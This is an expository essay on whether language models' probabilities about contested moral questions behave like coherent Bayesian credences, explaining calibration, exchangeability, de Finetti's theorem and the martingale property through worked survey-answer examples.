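# Do pretrained sequence models represent uncertainty about values coherently?

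## Next-token prediction, in-context learning and Bayesian updating

A language model is a computer program that reads text and gives a probability for each item that might come next. Developers build one by adjusting its weights, which are billions of numerical settings, until it predicts a very large body of writing well. The finished model can give a probability for an answer to any question, including contested moral questions. For example, given the text "Is it wrong to eat meat?", it might put 60% on "yes" and 40% on "no". Is that 60% a belief? Could it be a coherent belief, one that is consistent with the model's answers to related questions and changes sensibly with new evidence?

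Philosophers use the word *credence* for a degree of belief in a claim, expressed as a probability. On the Bayesian account, a reasoner's credences should obey the laws of probability, and the reasoner should revise them by a fixed rule when new evidence arrives. To compare a language model with such a reasoner, we first need to know what probabilities the model supplies.

### From next tokens to whole texts

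A model predicts *tokens*, which are words, parts of words and punctuation marks. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, describe a language model as a function from a sequence of tokens to a probability distribution over the tokens in its vocabulary. To write text, software draws one token from that distribution, adds it to the end of the sequence and runs the model again.

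These one-step probabilities also fix the probability of a whole text, through the chain rule:

p(w₁, w₂, …, wₙ) = p(w₁) × p(w₂ | w₁) × … × p(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

The upright bar means "given". Suppose a prompt lists different people's answers to the question about meat, one after another, and each answer is a single token. A model might put 0.60 on "yes" for the first person and 0.67 on "yes" for the second, given the first "yes". Given the answers before each one, it might then put 0.28 on "no" for the third person and 0.63 on "yes" for the fourth. The product of these four probabilities, about 0.07, is the model's probability for the list "yes, yes, no, yes". A model that only predicts one step ahead therefore has a joint distribution, which is a probability for every possible list of answers.

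Pretraining, the long first stage of training, scores each prediction by its *log loss*, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. With natural logarithms, a probability of 0.60 gives a loss of 0.51 and a probability of 0.28 gives a loss of 1.27. Since the logarithm of a product is a sum, the losses at each step add up to minus the logarithm of the whole sequence's probability, so a low total loss means a high probability for the sequence. Ye and Namkoong (2024) use this identity in *Exchangeable Sequence Models Quantify Uncertainty Over Latent Concepts* to connect pretraining with statistical inference.

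Log loss rewards a model for matching frequencies. If 60% of the answers in the training text are "yes" and the model always says 80%, its average loss is 0.778. Had it said 60%, the loss would have been 0.673, and no other forecast does better. The gap of 0.105 is the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence* of the model's distribution p from the true distribution q:

KL(q ‖ p) = Σ q(x) log [ q(x) / p(x) ]

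It is zero only when the two distributions are the same. But the relevant distribution here is that of the text. *Express Your Doubts* (Wagner and Abend, 2025) gives the example that language models tend to describe bananas as green, presumably because people seldom write that a banana is yellow. A perfect predictor of text would also reproduce that bias.

### Learning from the prompt

A model's predictions depend on its prompt, so it can use new evidence after training has ended. In *in-context learning*, a model uses examples in its prompt to change its predictions, while its weights stay the same. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) introduced the term and tested GPT-3, a model with 175 billion weights, by putting up to about a hundred worked examples of a task before a new case. GPT-3 answered 64.3% of the TriviaQA quiz questions correctly with only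 an instruction, 68.0% with one example and 71.2% with several.

Brown and colleagues left open whether the model learns a new task from such examples or recognises one from its training. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, call the mechanisms inside the network "still largely unknown" but offer a partial explanation. Running a model on a prompt with context is mathematically equivalent to running it without the context but with slightly altered weights in one of its layers.

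The list of survey answers is about the simplest possible case of in-context learning. Each answer is a data point, and the question is whether the model's probability that the next answer is "yes" changes as a Bayesian's would as the list grows.

### What a Bayesian does with the same answers

A Bayesian statistician who saw the list would posit a *latent variable*, an unobserved quantity that, once known, would make the observations independent of one another. Here the natural choice is θ, the share of the population that would answer "yes". To keep the arithmetic small, let θ be either 0.4 or 0.8, and let the statistician begin with a credence of one half in each. This starting credence is the *prior*. Bayes' rule then gives the *posterior*, the credence after seeing the data:

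P(θ | answers) = P(answers | θ) P(θ) / Σ P(answers | θ′) P(θ′)

where the sum runs over every candidate value θ′. If θ is 0.8, the list "yes, yes, no, yes" has probability 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.1024. If θ is 0.4, it has probability 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.0384. The priors are equal and cancel, so the posterior is in the ratio 8 to 3: a credence of 0.73 that θ is 0.8, and 0.27 that it is 0.4.

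A prediction for the fifth person averages over both possibilities in proportion to current belief. This average is the *posterior predictive*:

P(next is "yes" | answers) = Σ P("yes" | θ) P(θ | answers) = 0.8 × 8/11 + 0.4 × 3/11 ≈ 0.69

The statistician began at 0.60 and is now at 0.69. Along the way, the statistician gave probabilities of 0.60 to the first "yes", 0.67 to the second, 0.28 to the "no" and 0.63 to the last "yes", the same four probabilities that the language model gave earlier. So a program that has no explicit θ and never applies Bayes' rule can still make the same predictions as someone who uses both. De Finetti's theorem gives a general condition under which a model's predictions must match Bayesian updating from some prior over θ.

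Satisfying Bayes' theorem is not enough to show that a sequence model is Bayesian. Wu (2026), in *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes*, separates the theorem as an identity, which relates probabilities within one distribution, from the norm that an agent ought to revise its credences accordingly. Every sequence model satisfies the identity, however poor its predictions. By the chain rule, its probability for a fifth answer given four is the probability of the five-answer list divided by that of the four-answer list. The substantive requirement is that the joint distribution should look like one that a fixed θ and a prior could have produced. Actual models sometimes fail to meet it. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, found violations in models up to GPT-4, and *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) reports inaccurate updating in newer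 models when they answer without first reasoning in writing.

The latent variable also divides uncertainty into two parts. *Epistemic uncertainty* is doubt about θ, which more data of the same kind would reduce. *Aleatoric uncertainty* is the variation that would remain even if θ were known, because people in the same population give different answers. In the example, the variance of the first answer is 0.24, of which 0.04 comes from doubt about θ and 0.20 from disagreement between people. After four answers the epistemic part has fallen to about 0.032, and with enough answers it would go to zero.

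A single prediction of 60% cannot show how much of each kind of uncertainty it contains. A second statistician who is certain that θ is 0.6 also predicts 60%, and keeps predicting it whatever the next four people answer. Falck and colleagues point out more generally that, for yes/no data, one-step predictions do not identify the distribution over θ, while longer simulated sequences do. The difference matters a good deal for a moral question, because not knowing what most people think is quite different from knowing that they are split 60 to 40.

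### Accuracy, calibration and coherence

Asking whether the 60% is any good could mean asking about any of three properties, which evaluations often conflate. *Accuracy* is how often a model's most probable answer is right. *Calibration* is how closely stated probabilities match observed frequencies. If a model is well calibrated, claims it gives 70% come true 70% of the time. *Coherence* is whether a set of probabilities, or of predictions before and after updating, is consistent with a single joint probability distribution.

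A model can have any one of these without the other two:

- Accuracy only: a model gives 0.7 to every true claim and 0.6 to its negation. It favours the right side every time, yet its 0.7s always come true, its 0.6s never do, and each pair adds up to 1.3.
- Calibration only: a model gets 30% of four-option questions right and attaches 30% to any option put to it. The confidence matches its success rate, but its success rate is poor and the four options add up to 120%.
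- Coherence only: a model gives 0.95 to each of a hundred unrelated falsehoods and 0.05 to each of their negations.

The 0.7 and 0.6 come from *Beyond Calibration* by Li, He and Li (2026), who use them to show what a calibration test on one form of question can miss. The constant 30% is a version of an example in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* by Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026). They add that calibration always depends on both the model and the set of questions. A model perfectly calibrated on a whole test is badly calibrated on the questions it got wrong, and may be badly calibrated on a topic the test hardly covers.

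Measuring accuracy or calibration requires known correct answers. We can check the prediction "the next person will say yes" by asking the next person, but there is no agreed answer to whether eating meat is wrong. Coherence checks are attractive for moral questions because they don't require one. Anyone can ask a model for its probability that eating meat is wrong and its probability that it is not wrong, and see whether the two add up to one. But coherence is a weak property. Li and colleagues describe a system that faces three exclusive labels and always answers 1/3 to "is it this one?" and 2/3 to "is it not this one?". The system is perfectly coherent and, since exactly one of the three labels applies, also calibrated, but its answers give the user no information about which label is correct.

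### Which model, and which number

"The model's probability" depends on how developers trained the model and on the method used to extract the number, although the discussion so far has treated it as a single quantity.

A *base model* has been trained only to predict text, using log loss. An *instruction-tuned* model, the kind behind a chatbot, has been trained further to follow instructions and please users. This further training often uses rewards, and as Wagner and Abend point out, each reward is given for a single response, not for a distribution over responses. The average reward is highest when the model puts all its probability on the best response, although developers normally add a penalty for straying too far from the pretrained model. Training may therefore push a model that began with 60% on "yes" towards 100%, or towards politely refusing to take sides.

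Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, compared the base and tuned versions of six models. They used four-option exam questions from 57 subjects, sorted the models' probabilities into ten bands, and averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy across the bands. Tuning raised accuracy by 3.7 percentage points on average, but it also roughly tripled the calibration gap, from 0.06 to 0.19, and the usual chat format raised it to 0.22. The effect can be stronger on opinions. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization*, describe models that give almost the same answers every time to survey questions about politics and morality on which people disagree widely. A figure like 60% on the meat question is therefore more likely from a base model.

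Within either kind of model there are two main ways to get a number. One can read the *token probabilities*, comparing what the model gives to "yes" and to "no" as the next token. Or one can ask for a *stated probability*, a figure such as "60%" that the model writes out as text. (Asking the same question many times and counting the answers is a third method, but it approximates the token probabilities.)

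Token probabilities need some care. A model may spread its "yes" over several wordings, such as "Yes" and "I think so", and the software has a setting called temperature, T, which sharpens or flattens the distribution. The network gives each token k a raw score xₖ, and the probability is

pₖ = exp(xₖ / T) / Σ exp(xᵢ / T)

With only two possible answers, an answer that has a probability of 60% at temperature T = 1 has 69% at T = 0.5 and 55% at T = 2. Keeling and Street suggest T = 1, the usual value in training, as the least arbitrary choice. Matta and colleagues note that even at T = 1, the spread in a model's sampled answers comes from the random draw, and treating it as doubt about the world requires an extra assumption.

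The two readings often disagree. Hu and colleagues describe models that correctly state 70% when the prompt says a coin lands heads 70% of the time, but assign a different probability to the token "heads". Li and colleagues tested one open model, Qwen3.8-27B, on 480 pairs of a statement and its negation. The two probabilities in each pair should sum to one, but the sum was off by an average of 0.293 in the token reading and 0.122 in the stated reading. There is also some evidence of a split inside the network. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that information about whether an answer is correct and information about the confidence the model will state lie along almost perpendicular directions in the model's internal activity.

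Wagner and Abend think that the probabilities a model states, rather than its token probabilities, are the right ones to use for claims about the world. If a coin favours heads, for example, the model can state the coin's bias directly. Its token probabilities may instead reflect how people write about coins, or the fact that someone who wants to guess right should say "heads" every time. On this view, much of what researchers call overconfidence in tuned models is a mistake about what token probabilities measure. The argument seems right about what to ask for, though Wagner and Abend accept that the probability a model states may not be a good one.

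Keeling and Street (2024) judged the evidence inconclusive on whether a model's stated numbers express credences, partly because each number is a random draw that could have come out differently. More recent evidence is more favorable. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) gave each model 16 different prompts about the same unknown, for 500 cases in each of three domains: kidney disease, a game of hidden roles, and the results of social science experiments. For each case, they inferred a single number, a supposed degree of belief, from some of the responses and used it to predict the others. The predictions were good for the most capable models, and a single stated probability had over 90% of the predictive power of the full inference. This is a fair reason to treat such numbers as working credences on matters of fact. However, a fact settles each case in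 these three domains, and there may be no such fact for the question about meat.

Interpreting the 60% requires answering two questions. The first is whether the predictions are coherent, meaning that a single joint distribution could produce the model's answers regardless of the order of the evidence or the wording of the question. The second is what the predictions are about, since "uncertainty about values" could mean uncertainty about what people say or about what is right. According to survey figures that Wagner and Abend cite, a model that matched American opinion would assign a probability of about 10% to a flat Earth. Even if its probabilities were perfectly coherent, they would describe what Americans believe rather than the shape of the Earth.

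## Exchangeability and de Finetti's theorem

A Bayesian who assumes a fixed share θ gives a list of answers the same probability whatever order they come in. If θ is equally likely to be 0.4 or 0.8, "yes, yes, no, yes" and "no, yes, yes, yes" both have probability 0.07, because multiplying the same numbers in a different order gives the same result. In the 1930s the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved conversely that if someone's probabilities for an endless sequence of yes/no answers never depend on the order, their predictions are exactly those of a Bayesian with some prior over θ. We can therefore look for a prior in a language model's predictions without having to find anything like θ inside the model.

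### Exchangeability and independence

A sequence of n answers is *exchangeable* if every reordering of it has the same probability. For every list of answers and every permutation π of the positions 1 to n,

p(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) = p(x_π(1), x_π(2), …, x_π(n))

An infinite sequence is exchangeable if, for every n, reordering its first n terms doesn't change their joint probability. Yes/no lists of the same length with the same number of "yes" answers are reorderings of each other, so they have the same probability. There are 1,024 possible lists of ten answers but only eleven possible counts, and the probabilities of those eleven counts fix the probability of every list. *Exchangeability* (de Cooman, 2011) notes that once we have seen some of the answers, the remaining ones are still exchangeable, and our predictions about them depend on the past answers only through the counts.

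Independent answers with the same probability of "yes" are always exchangeable, but exchangeable answers are usually dependent. Fortini and Petrone (2024), in *Exchangeability, prediction and predictive modeling in Bayesian statistics*, point out that a Bayesian needs this dependence to learn from the data, because under independence the earlier answers don't change the probability of the next one. The statistician described earlier, who was certain that θ is 0.6, can't learn from the answers for this reason. Answers can be dependent even if the respondents have never met, because each answer is evidence about the population and therefore about the next person.

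### Some rules for predicting the next answer

An old rule for predicting the next answer, usually credited to Laplace, gives "yes" the probability

(yes answers so far + 1) / (answers so far + 2)

Before anyone has answered, the probability of "yes" is 1/2. After one "yes" it is 2/3, and after two it is 3/4, which leaves 1/4 for "no". The list "yes, yes, no" therefore has probability 1/2 × 2/3 × 1/4 = 1/12. For "yes, no, yes", the first "yes" has probability 1/2, the "no" has 1/3 and the last "yes" has 2/4, so the product is again 1/12.

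The order of the answers doesn't affect the probability of the sequence. The denominators are always 2, 3 and 4, and the first "yes" always contributes a numerator of 1 and the second a numerator of 2, wherever they fall. The same is true of the "no" answers. Fortini and Petrone describe the rule's physical counterpart, the Pólya urn. The urn starts with one white ball and one black ball. You draw a ball at random, put it back with another of the same colour, and repeat. The +1/+2 rule gives the chance of white at each draw, with "white" in place of "yes".

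Suppose the first answer is "yes" or "no" with probability 1/2 each, and every later answer repeats the previous one with probability 0.8. Then "yes, yes, no" has probability 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.08, while "yes, no, yes" has probability 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.02. The second list is less probable because the answer changes twice instead of once. This is a consistent probability distribution, but it isn't exchangeable, so no prior over a fixed share of "yes" could produce it.

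A rule can ignore the order of the answers it has already seen and still not be exchangeable. Suppose a rule gives probability 0.8 to whichever answer has been more common so far, and 0.5 to each if they are tied. It uses only the counts, but it gives "yes, yes, no" a probability of 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.08 and "yes, no, yes" a probability of 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.05.

| Rule | yes, yes, no | yes, no, yes | no, yes, yes |
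|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| +1/+2 | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.083 |
| Follow the majority | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Repeat the last answer | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.08 |

According to Fortini and Petrone, an infinite sequence is exchangeable if and only if two conditions hold at every point. The prediction must depend only on the counts so far, and the next two answers must be exactly as likely to be "yes then no" as "no then yes". The majority rule fails the second condition. After a single "yes", it gives "yes then no" a probability of 0.16 and "no then yes" a probability of 0.10. The +1/+2 rule meets both conditions, because swapping the next two answers only swaps the numerators in the product.

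*Architectural and Inferential Inductive Biases For Exchangeable Sequence Modeling* (Mittal, Li and colleagues, 2025) examines several transformers (the type of network behind most language models) designed to ignore the order of past data. Earlier researchers had assumed that this design made the models exchangeable, but the paper proves that it does not, because such a network can still violate the condition on future answers. Checking that the next prediction stays the same when the examples in a prompt are shuffled therefore tests only half of what exchangeability requires.

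### The theorem and why it holds

Gavalakis, Johnson and Kontoyiannis (2024), in *Finite de Finetti bounds in relative entropy*, state the yes/no version as follows. If an infinite sequence of yes/no answers is exchangeable, there is exactly one probability distribution μ over the numbers from 0 to 1 such that, for every n, a particular list of n answers containing s "yes" answers has probability

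p(x₁, …, xₙ) = ∫ θˢ (1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ˢ dμ(θ)

The integral takes the probability that someone who knows θ and treats the answers as independent would assign to the list, and averages it over θ with weights given by μ. The formula therefore describes a two-stage process in which a share θ is drawn from the prior μ, and then each person says "yes" with probability θ. In the statistician's earlier example, μ puts half its weight on 0.4 and half on 0.8. For the +1/+2 rule, μ spreads its weight evenly from 0 to 1. We can check this for "yes, yes, no" by averaging θ²(1 − θ) over that range, which gives 1/3 − 1/4 = 1/12.

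The reason behind the theorem is fairly simple. Suppose we learn that exactly 600 of the first 1,000 people will say "yes", but not which ones. Exchangeability makes every arrangement of the 600 "yes" and 400 "no" answers equally probable. The first three answers then behave like three slips from a well-mixed urn, drawn without putting any back, and the chance of "yes, yes, no" is

600/1000 × 599/999 × 400/998 ≈ 0.1442

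If we had put each slip back, the draws would have been independent and the chance would have been 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.1440. With a list of only ten people, six of whom say "yes", the two figures are further apart: 0.167 without putting slips back and 0.144 with putting them back. As the list grows, the difference shrinks to zero and the share of "yes" answers settles to a limit, θ. We don't know what the share will be, so we average over its possible values, and the weights in that average become μ.

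A given set of predictions determines μ uniquely. The probability that the first n people all say "yes" is the average of θⁿ under μ, and the averages for every n together determine a distribution on the interval from 0 to 1. Under the +1/+2 rule, these averages are 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, and only the uniform distribution has them.

Anyone with exchangeable predictions therefore has a latent variable and a prior over it, whether or not they have ever thought in such terms. The latent variable is the long-run share of "yes" answers. Updating also comes for free, since conditioning the joint distribution on some answers amounts to applying Bayes' rule to μ. As Fortini and Petrone explain, the predicted probability and the observed share then converge to the same limit with probability one. (Exchangeable predictions have the martingale property too, meaning that the current prediction equals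 the average prediction after simulated further data.)

However, that "probability one" is calculated under the predictor's own prior, which may be a poor one. Suppose 600 of 1,000 people say "yes". The +1/+2 rule gives the next "yes" a probability of 601/1002, or almost exactly 60%. The statistician who allows only 0.4 and 0.8 becomes practically certain that θ is 0.4, which fits the data better than 0.8, and predicts 40%. Both predictors are exchangeable and update correctly. A language model could likewise pass every test of exchangeability and still have a hidden prior that excludes the true value.

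### Predictions without parameters

De Finetti also used the theorem to avoid speaking of independent events with a constant but unknown probability, a common phrase among statisticians that he thought made no sense. Cifarelli and Regazzini (1996), in *De Finetti's Contribution to Probability and Statistics*, explain his objection with two examples. If someone draws balls, with replacement, from an urn of unknown composition, we can assign probabilities to the composition because anyone can open the urn and count the balls. If someone tosses a bent coin, we could never check its "unknown probability" of heads, so on de Finetti's view we should not assign probabilities to it. In both cases the order of the results seems irrelevant, and that judgment about observable events is enough to support learning from experience.

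This is the *predictive view* of Bayesian statistics, on which only observable quantities need probabilities. Almost nothing is lost by leaving out θ. Instead of asking for a credence that θ is above 0.6, we can ask for a credence that more than 600 of the next 1,000 people will say "yes". Before any data, the +1/+2 rule makes every count from 0 to 1,000 equally probable, so this credence is 400/1001, or about 40%. The even prior over θ also gives a 40% probability that θ is above 0.6.

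Fortini and Petrone's modern restatement starts from the prediction rule. A statistician specifies how to predict each observation from the earlier ones, and this fixes a joint distribution for the whole sequence. If the rule is exchangeable, it implies a model and a prior, which the statistician may work out later or not at all. They give the example of the Indian buffet process, which predicts which features a new object will have and was already in use when researchers found the prior it implies.

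Fortini and Petrone also insist that a prediction rule is a rule for learning and need not describe the mechanism that generates the data. Similarly, exchangeability expresses what someone knows about a sequence, not a physical property of it. For example, the composition of a real urn is fixed before the first draw, and nobody sampled it from a prior. The prior describes what the person drawing the balls knows about the composition.

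This way of thinking suits language models because they consist of a prediction rule and have no stated prior. Ye and Namkoong apply it to sequence models, arguing that if a model is exchangeable, its uncertainty about the latent variable is the same as its uncertainty about a long run of future observations. They also point out that although θ is never observed, researchers can hide some of the answers and score a model's predictions of them, which is how developers already evaluate models.

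Strict followers of de Finetti would hesitate over the θ in the theorem, because it is the limit of an infinite sequence, which nobody can observe. Cifarelli and Regazzini therefore prefer a weaker statement of the theorem that stays with finite sets of observations, since statisticians who use the stronger one may be tempted to draw conclusions about a θ that doesn't correspond to anything observable. This problem is manageable for the question about meat. A country's adults are a finite population, and one could in principle ask them all, so their share of "yes" answers, though not a moral truth, is more like the contents of an urn than the bias of a coin. But a finite population raises another difficulty, because the theorem holds exactly only for infinite sequences.

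### Finite sequences

The smallest counterexample has two answers. Suppose a radio programme always invites one guest who thinks eating meat is wrong and one who doesn't, and tosses a coin to decide who speaks first. "Yes, no" and "no, yes" each have probability 1/2, while "yes, yes" and "no, no" have probability zero. The pair is exchangeable, but Gavalakis and colleagues, who credit the example to the statistician Persi Diaconis, show that no prior over θ can reproduce it. Under any prior, the probability of "yes, yes" is the average of θ², which is zero only if θ is certain to be 0, and the probability of "no, no" is the average of (1 − θ)², which is zero only if θ is certain to be 1, so they can't both be zero.

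With a prior over θ, one "yes" can never make the next "yes" less probable, because it can only shift belief towards higher values of θ. On the radio programme, where the two guests always disagree, one "yes" makes the next impossible. The effect is weaker in a larger balanced panel. If ten of twenty panellists are on each side and eight of the first ten speakers say "yes", only two of the remaining ten will say "yes", so the correct probability of "yes" for the next speaker is 20%. These sequences cannot be extended indefinitely and remain exchangeable. If a third guest joined the radio programme, exchangeability would require every pair of guests to disagree, which is impossible with only two possible answers.

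De Finetti's theorem nearly holds for a finite sequence that is long compared with the part we care about. Diaconis and Freedman (1980), in *Finite Exchangeable Sequences*, proved that when k answers are the start of an exchangeable sequence of n answers, some mixture of independent sequences gives every event a probability within ck/n of its actual probability, where c is the number of possible answers. For yes/no answers, the bound is 2k/n, which is 2 percentage points for the first 10 answers out of 1,000. For two answers out of two, it is 200 percentage points and therefore uninformative.

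The proof compares draws with and without replacement, as in the urn of 1,000 slips. Diaconis and Freedman gave examples showing that the rate k/n cannot be improved. If there is no limit on the number of possible answers, as when people reply in their own words, the bound becomes k(k − 1)/n. Ten free-form answers out of 1,000 could be off by up to 4.5 percentage points.

A language model's prompt length is limited, so its sequences are always finite. This matters little in practice if the model stays exchangeable over long lists. If a model were exchangeable over 10,000 answers, its probabilities for the first 100 would be within 2 percentage points of a proper Bayesian's.

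### Respondents from different groups

Suppose the survey covers two countries and each answer is labeled with the person's country. Swapping two answers from the same country should make no difference, but swapping answers between countries might, because a "yes" from one is not the same evidence as a "yes" from the other. De Finetti called this *partial exchangeability*. Fortini and Petrone recount his example of two coins. If the coins look identical, we may treat all the tosses as one exchangeable sequence, and if they are completely different, as two unrelated sequences. If they look almost alike, tosses of one should still influence our predictions about the other, though less directly.

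The theorem extends to this case. Each group j gets its own long-run share θⱼ, and the prior becomes a joint distribution over all the shares. For two countries, with s₁ "yes" answers out of n₁ in the first and s₂ out of n₂ in the second, a particular pair of lists has probability

∫ θ₁^s₁ (1 − θ₁)^(n₁ − s₁) θ₂^s₂ (1 − θ₂)^(n₂ − s₂) dμ(θ₁, θ₂)

How much one country's answers reveal about the other depends on how the prior links the two shares. Let each share be 0.4 or 0.8 with equal probability, as before, and let there be an 80% chance that the countries have the same share. Suppose four people in the first country answer "yes, yes, no, yes". The predicted probability of a "yes" rises from 0.60 to 0.69 for a fifth person there, and from 0.60 to about 0.65 for the first person in the second country. The prediction for the second country would also rise to 0.69 if the shares were certain to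 match, and would stay at 0.60 if they were independent.

The groups may or may not be exchangeable. Fortini and Petrone give the example of a clinical trial run in several hospitals. If all the hospitals give the same treatment, their names carry no information, and we can treat the hospitals as interchangeable draws from a wider distribution. If each hospital gives a different dose, we should expect similar results from hospitals with similar doses. A survey of unnamed towns resembles the first case, while a survey of named countries resembles the second, since we already know something about what people eat in each country. At the extreme, if a prompt gives every respondent's age, religion, diet and nationality, nearly every person is a group of one. All the evidence about the next person is then indirect, and the count of "yes" answers is no longer a sufficient summary.

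### When are answers to a moral question exchangeable?

Exchangeability is the natural assumption for an ordinary opinion poll. An interviewer picks people at random from one population, asks each of them the same question in private within a few days, and records the answers without names, so an answer's position in the list carries no information. The assumption applies to whole answers, not to the words in them. Ye and Namkoong likewise note that we expect to be able to reorder question-and-answer pairs, but not the tokens within them.

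Dates are the most obvious threat to exchangeability. Moral opinion can change over decades, and a list in date order would show the trend. Suppose 10 of the first 50 people say eating meat is wrong, and 30 of the next 50 do. The +1/+2 rule gives the next "yes" a probability of 41/102, or 40%, the same as if the 40 "yes" answers had been scattered evenly through the list. A sensible forecaster who knew the list was in date order would say something closer to 60%. If somebody had shuffled the answers and removed the dates, 40% would be reasonable, even though opinion had still changed.

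Patterns matter for the same reason. Cifarelli and Regazzini quote a passage from de Finetti's *La prévision* (1937) about a series of trials that alternates between favourable and unfavourable results. Someone who regards the trials as exchangeable must make the same prediction after this series as after an irregular series with the same number of each result. Most of us would expect the alternation to continue, and we would be right if, for example, the trials were speeches in a public debate where the chair calls speakers from each side in turn.

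In a meeting or a comment thread, later speakers may go along with earlier ones, and the repeat-the-last-answer rule is a crude model of that. The rule may still have a Bayesian interpretation, because it satisfies a different symmetry. It gives equal probability to sequences that begin with the same answer and contain the same changes and repetitions, such as "yes, yes, no, yes" and "yes, no, yes, yes", which each have probability 0.016. Fortini and Petrone call this *Markov exchangeability* and report a matching theorem of Diaconis and Freedman. If such a sequence is certain to keep returning to its first answer, it behaves like a process with fixed but unknown probabilities of moving from one answer to another. The latent variables are then the probability that "yes" follows "yes" and the probability that "yes" follows "no", rather than a single share. A model that violates exchangeability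 may therefore still be coherent and represent uncertainty about conformity as well as opinion.

Answers can be exchangeable even when speakers influence each other. Fortini and Petrone mention that the Pólya urn began as a model of contagion. Suppose each speaker at a meeting either copies a randomly chosen earlier speaker or, with a chance that shrinks as the meeting goes on, picks an answer by tossing a coin. With suitable chances, this is the +1/+2 rule again. Every order of the same answers is equally probable and a long-run share exists, but that share depends largely on the luck of the first few speakers, not on opinions people held when they arrived. A second meeting of the same people might settle at 20% where the first settled at 80%. We cannot tell this meeting from a poll of strangers from the probabilities alone, so we need to know how the answers arose to say what θ means.

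Exchangeability is hard to test in a language model because much of the text that models learn from consists of conversations, threads and dated articles, in which order carries information. A base model given a bare list of answers might reasonably treat it as a thread, so if its prediction changes when a researcher reorders the list, that could be good forecasting. A fairer test would state in the prompt that the answers are a random sample in shuffled order. Anyone who accepts that statement must give every order of the same answers the same probability, whatever they believe about dates, cultures or conformity. If a model's probabilities still depend on the order, either it has failed to use the statement or its predictions are not coherent with it.

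## The martingale property and posteriors built from simulated answers

The *martingale property* is a weaker condition than exchangeability and often easier to check. It requires a model's current prediction to equal the average of the predictions it will make after simulating further data. Suppose a model has seen four answers to the question about meat and gives the fifth person a 69% chance of saying "yes". We have the model simulate the fifth answer, add it to the list and predict the sixth. If we repeat this many times, starting from the same four answers each time, the predicted chance of a "yes" from the sixth person should still average 69%.

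Falck and colleagues motivate the martingale property with a drug trial. A company has results for 50 of its 100 patients and uses a language model to invent results for the rest. The invented results add no information about the drug, so on average they shouldn't change the forecast for the next real patient.

### How the property relates to exchangeability

Write pₙ for the probability of "yes" after n answers. One more simulated answer changes the prediction to either pₙ₊₁(yes) or pₙ₊₁(no), and the martingale property requires

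pₙ = pₙ × pₙ₊₁(yes) + (1 − pₙ) × pₙ₊₁(no)

After "yes, yes, no, yes", the +1/+2 rule gives a 2/3 probability that the next answer is "yes". Another "yes" would raise this to 5/7 and a "no" would lower it to 4/7. Each simulated answer changes the prediction, but the average prediction, weighted by the probability of each answer, is still 2/3 × 5/7 + 1/3 × 4/7 = 2/3.

The right-hand side of the equation is the probability, given the answers so far, that the person after next says "yes". The property therefore requires the next two people to have the same chance of saying "yes", and repeating the argument extends this to everyone later in the list. Berti, Pratelli and Rigo (2004), in *Limit theorems for a class of identically distributed random variables*, named such sequences *conditionally identically distributed*. Every exchangeable sequence has this property, because swapping the next two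 people leaves all the probabilities unchanged.

With yes/no answers, the martingale property and exchangeability are even more closely linked. The next person's chance of "yes" is P(yes, yes) + P(yes, no), and the following person's is P(yes, yes) + P(no, yes). The martingale property requires these to be equal, which happens exactly when "yes then no" is as likely as "no then yes". That is one of the two conditions for exchangeability given earlier, and the other is that predictions depend only on the counts. So if a rule has the martingale property but isn't exchangeable, its predictions must depend on the order of past answers.

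The following rule is an example. It starts at 0.5 and moves halfway towards each new answer, counting "yes" as 1 and "no" as 0. One "yes" takes the prediction to 0.75 and a second takes it to 0.875. From any prediction p, a "yes" leads to (p + 1)/2 and a "no" leads to p/2, so the average is

p × (p + 1)/2 + (1 − p) × p/2 = p

The halfway rule therefore has the martingale property. But it gives "yes, yes, no" a probability of 1/2 × 3/4 × 1/8 = 3/64 and "no, yes, yes" a probability of 1/2 × 1/4 × 5/8 = 5/64. It also weights recent answers far more than old ones. The probability it gives to "yes" next is 47% after "yes, yes, yes, no" and 91% after "no, yes, yes, yes".

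The table compares four rules after the first person has said "yes".

| Rule | Second person says "yes" | Third person says "yes" | Do only the counts matter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1/+2 | 0.67 | 0.67 | Yes |
| Move halfway | 0.75 | 0.75 | No |
| Follow the majority | 0.80 | 0.74 | Yes |
| Repeat the last answer | 0.80 | 0.68 | No |

Only the +1/+2 rule is exchangeable. The 0.68 in the last row is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2, and the figure falls towards 0.5 for people further down the list.

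Berti and colleagues describe a family of urns that includes the halfway rule. In a standard Pólya urn, we add one ball after each draw. If the number we add instead varies from draw to draw on a fixed schedule, the draws keep the martingale property but are no longer exchangeable. Adding two balls, then four, then eight gives the halfway rule, because each draw adds as many balls as the urn already holds.

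They also prove that a sequence is exchangeable if and only if every finite reordering of it has the martingale property. We can use this to show that the halfway rule doesn't produce exchangeable sequences. Suppose we learn the second person's answer before anyone else's, and it is "yes". The first person then has a 75% chance of having said "yes", while the third has an 81% chance. Testing a model only in the original order would miss this.

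### Where the predictions settle

Joseph Doob proved that a martingale with bounded values, such as probabilities, settles to a final value with probability one. The proof can treat the prediction as the price of a share. Its average future value equals its current value, so no trading strategy makes a profit on average. Suppose a trader buys whenever the price falls below 0.4 and sells whenever it rises above 0.6. Each completed trade gains at least 0.2, and the last, unfinished one loses at most 0.4. Since the average profit can't be above zero, the trader completes at most two trades on average. Endless swings between 0.4 and 0.6 therefore have probability zero, and the same argument applies to any other pair of levels.

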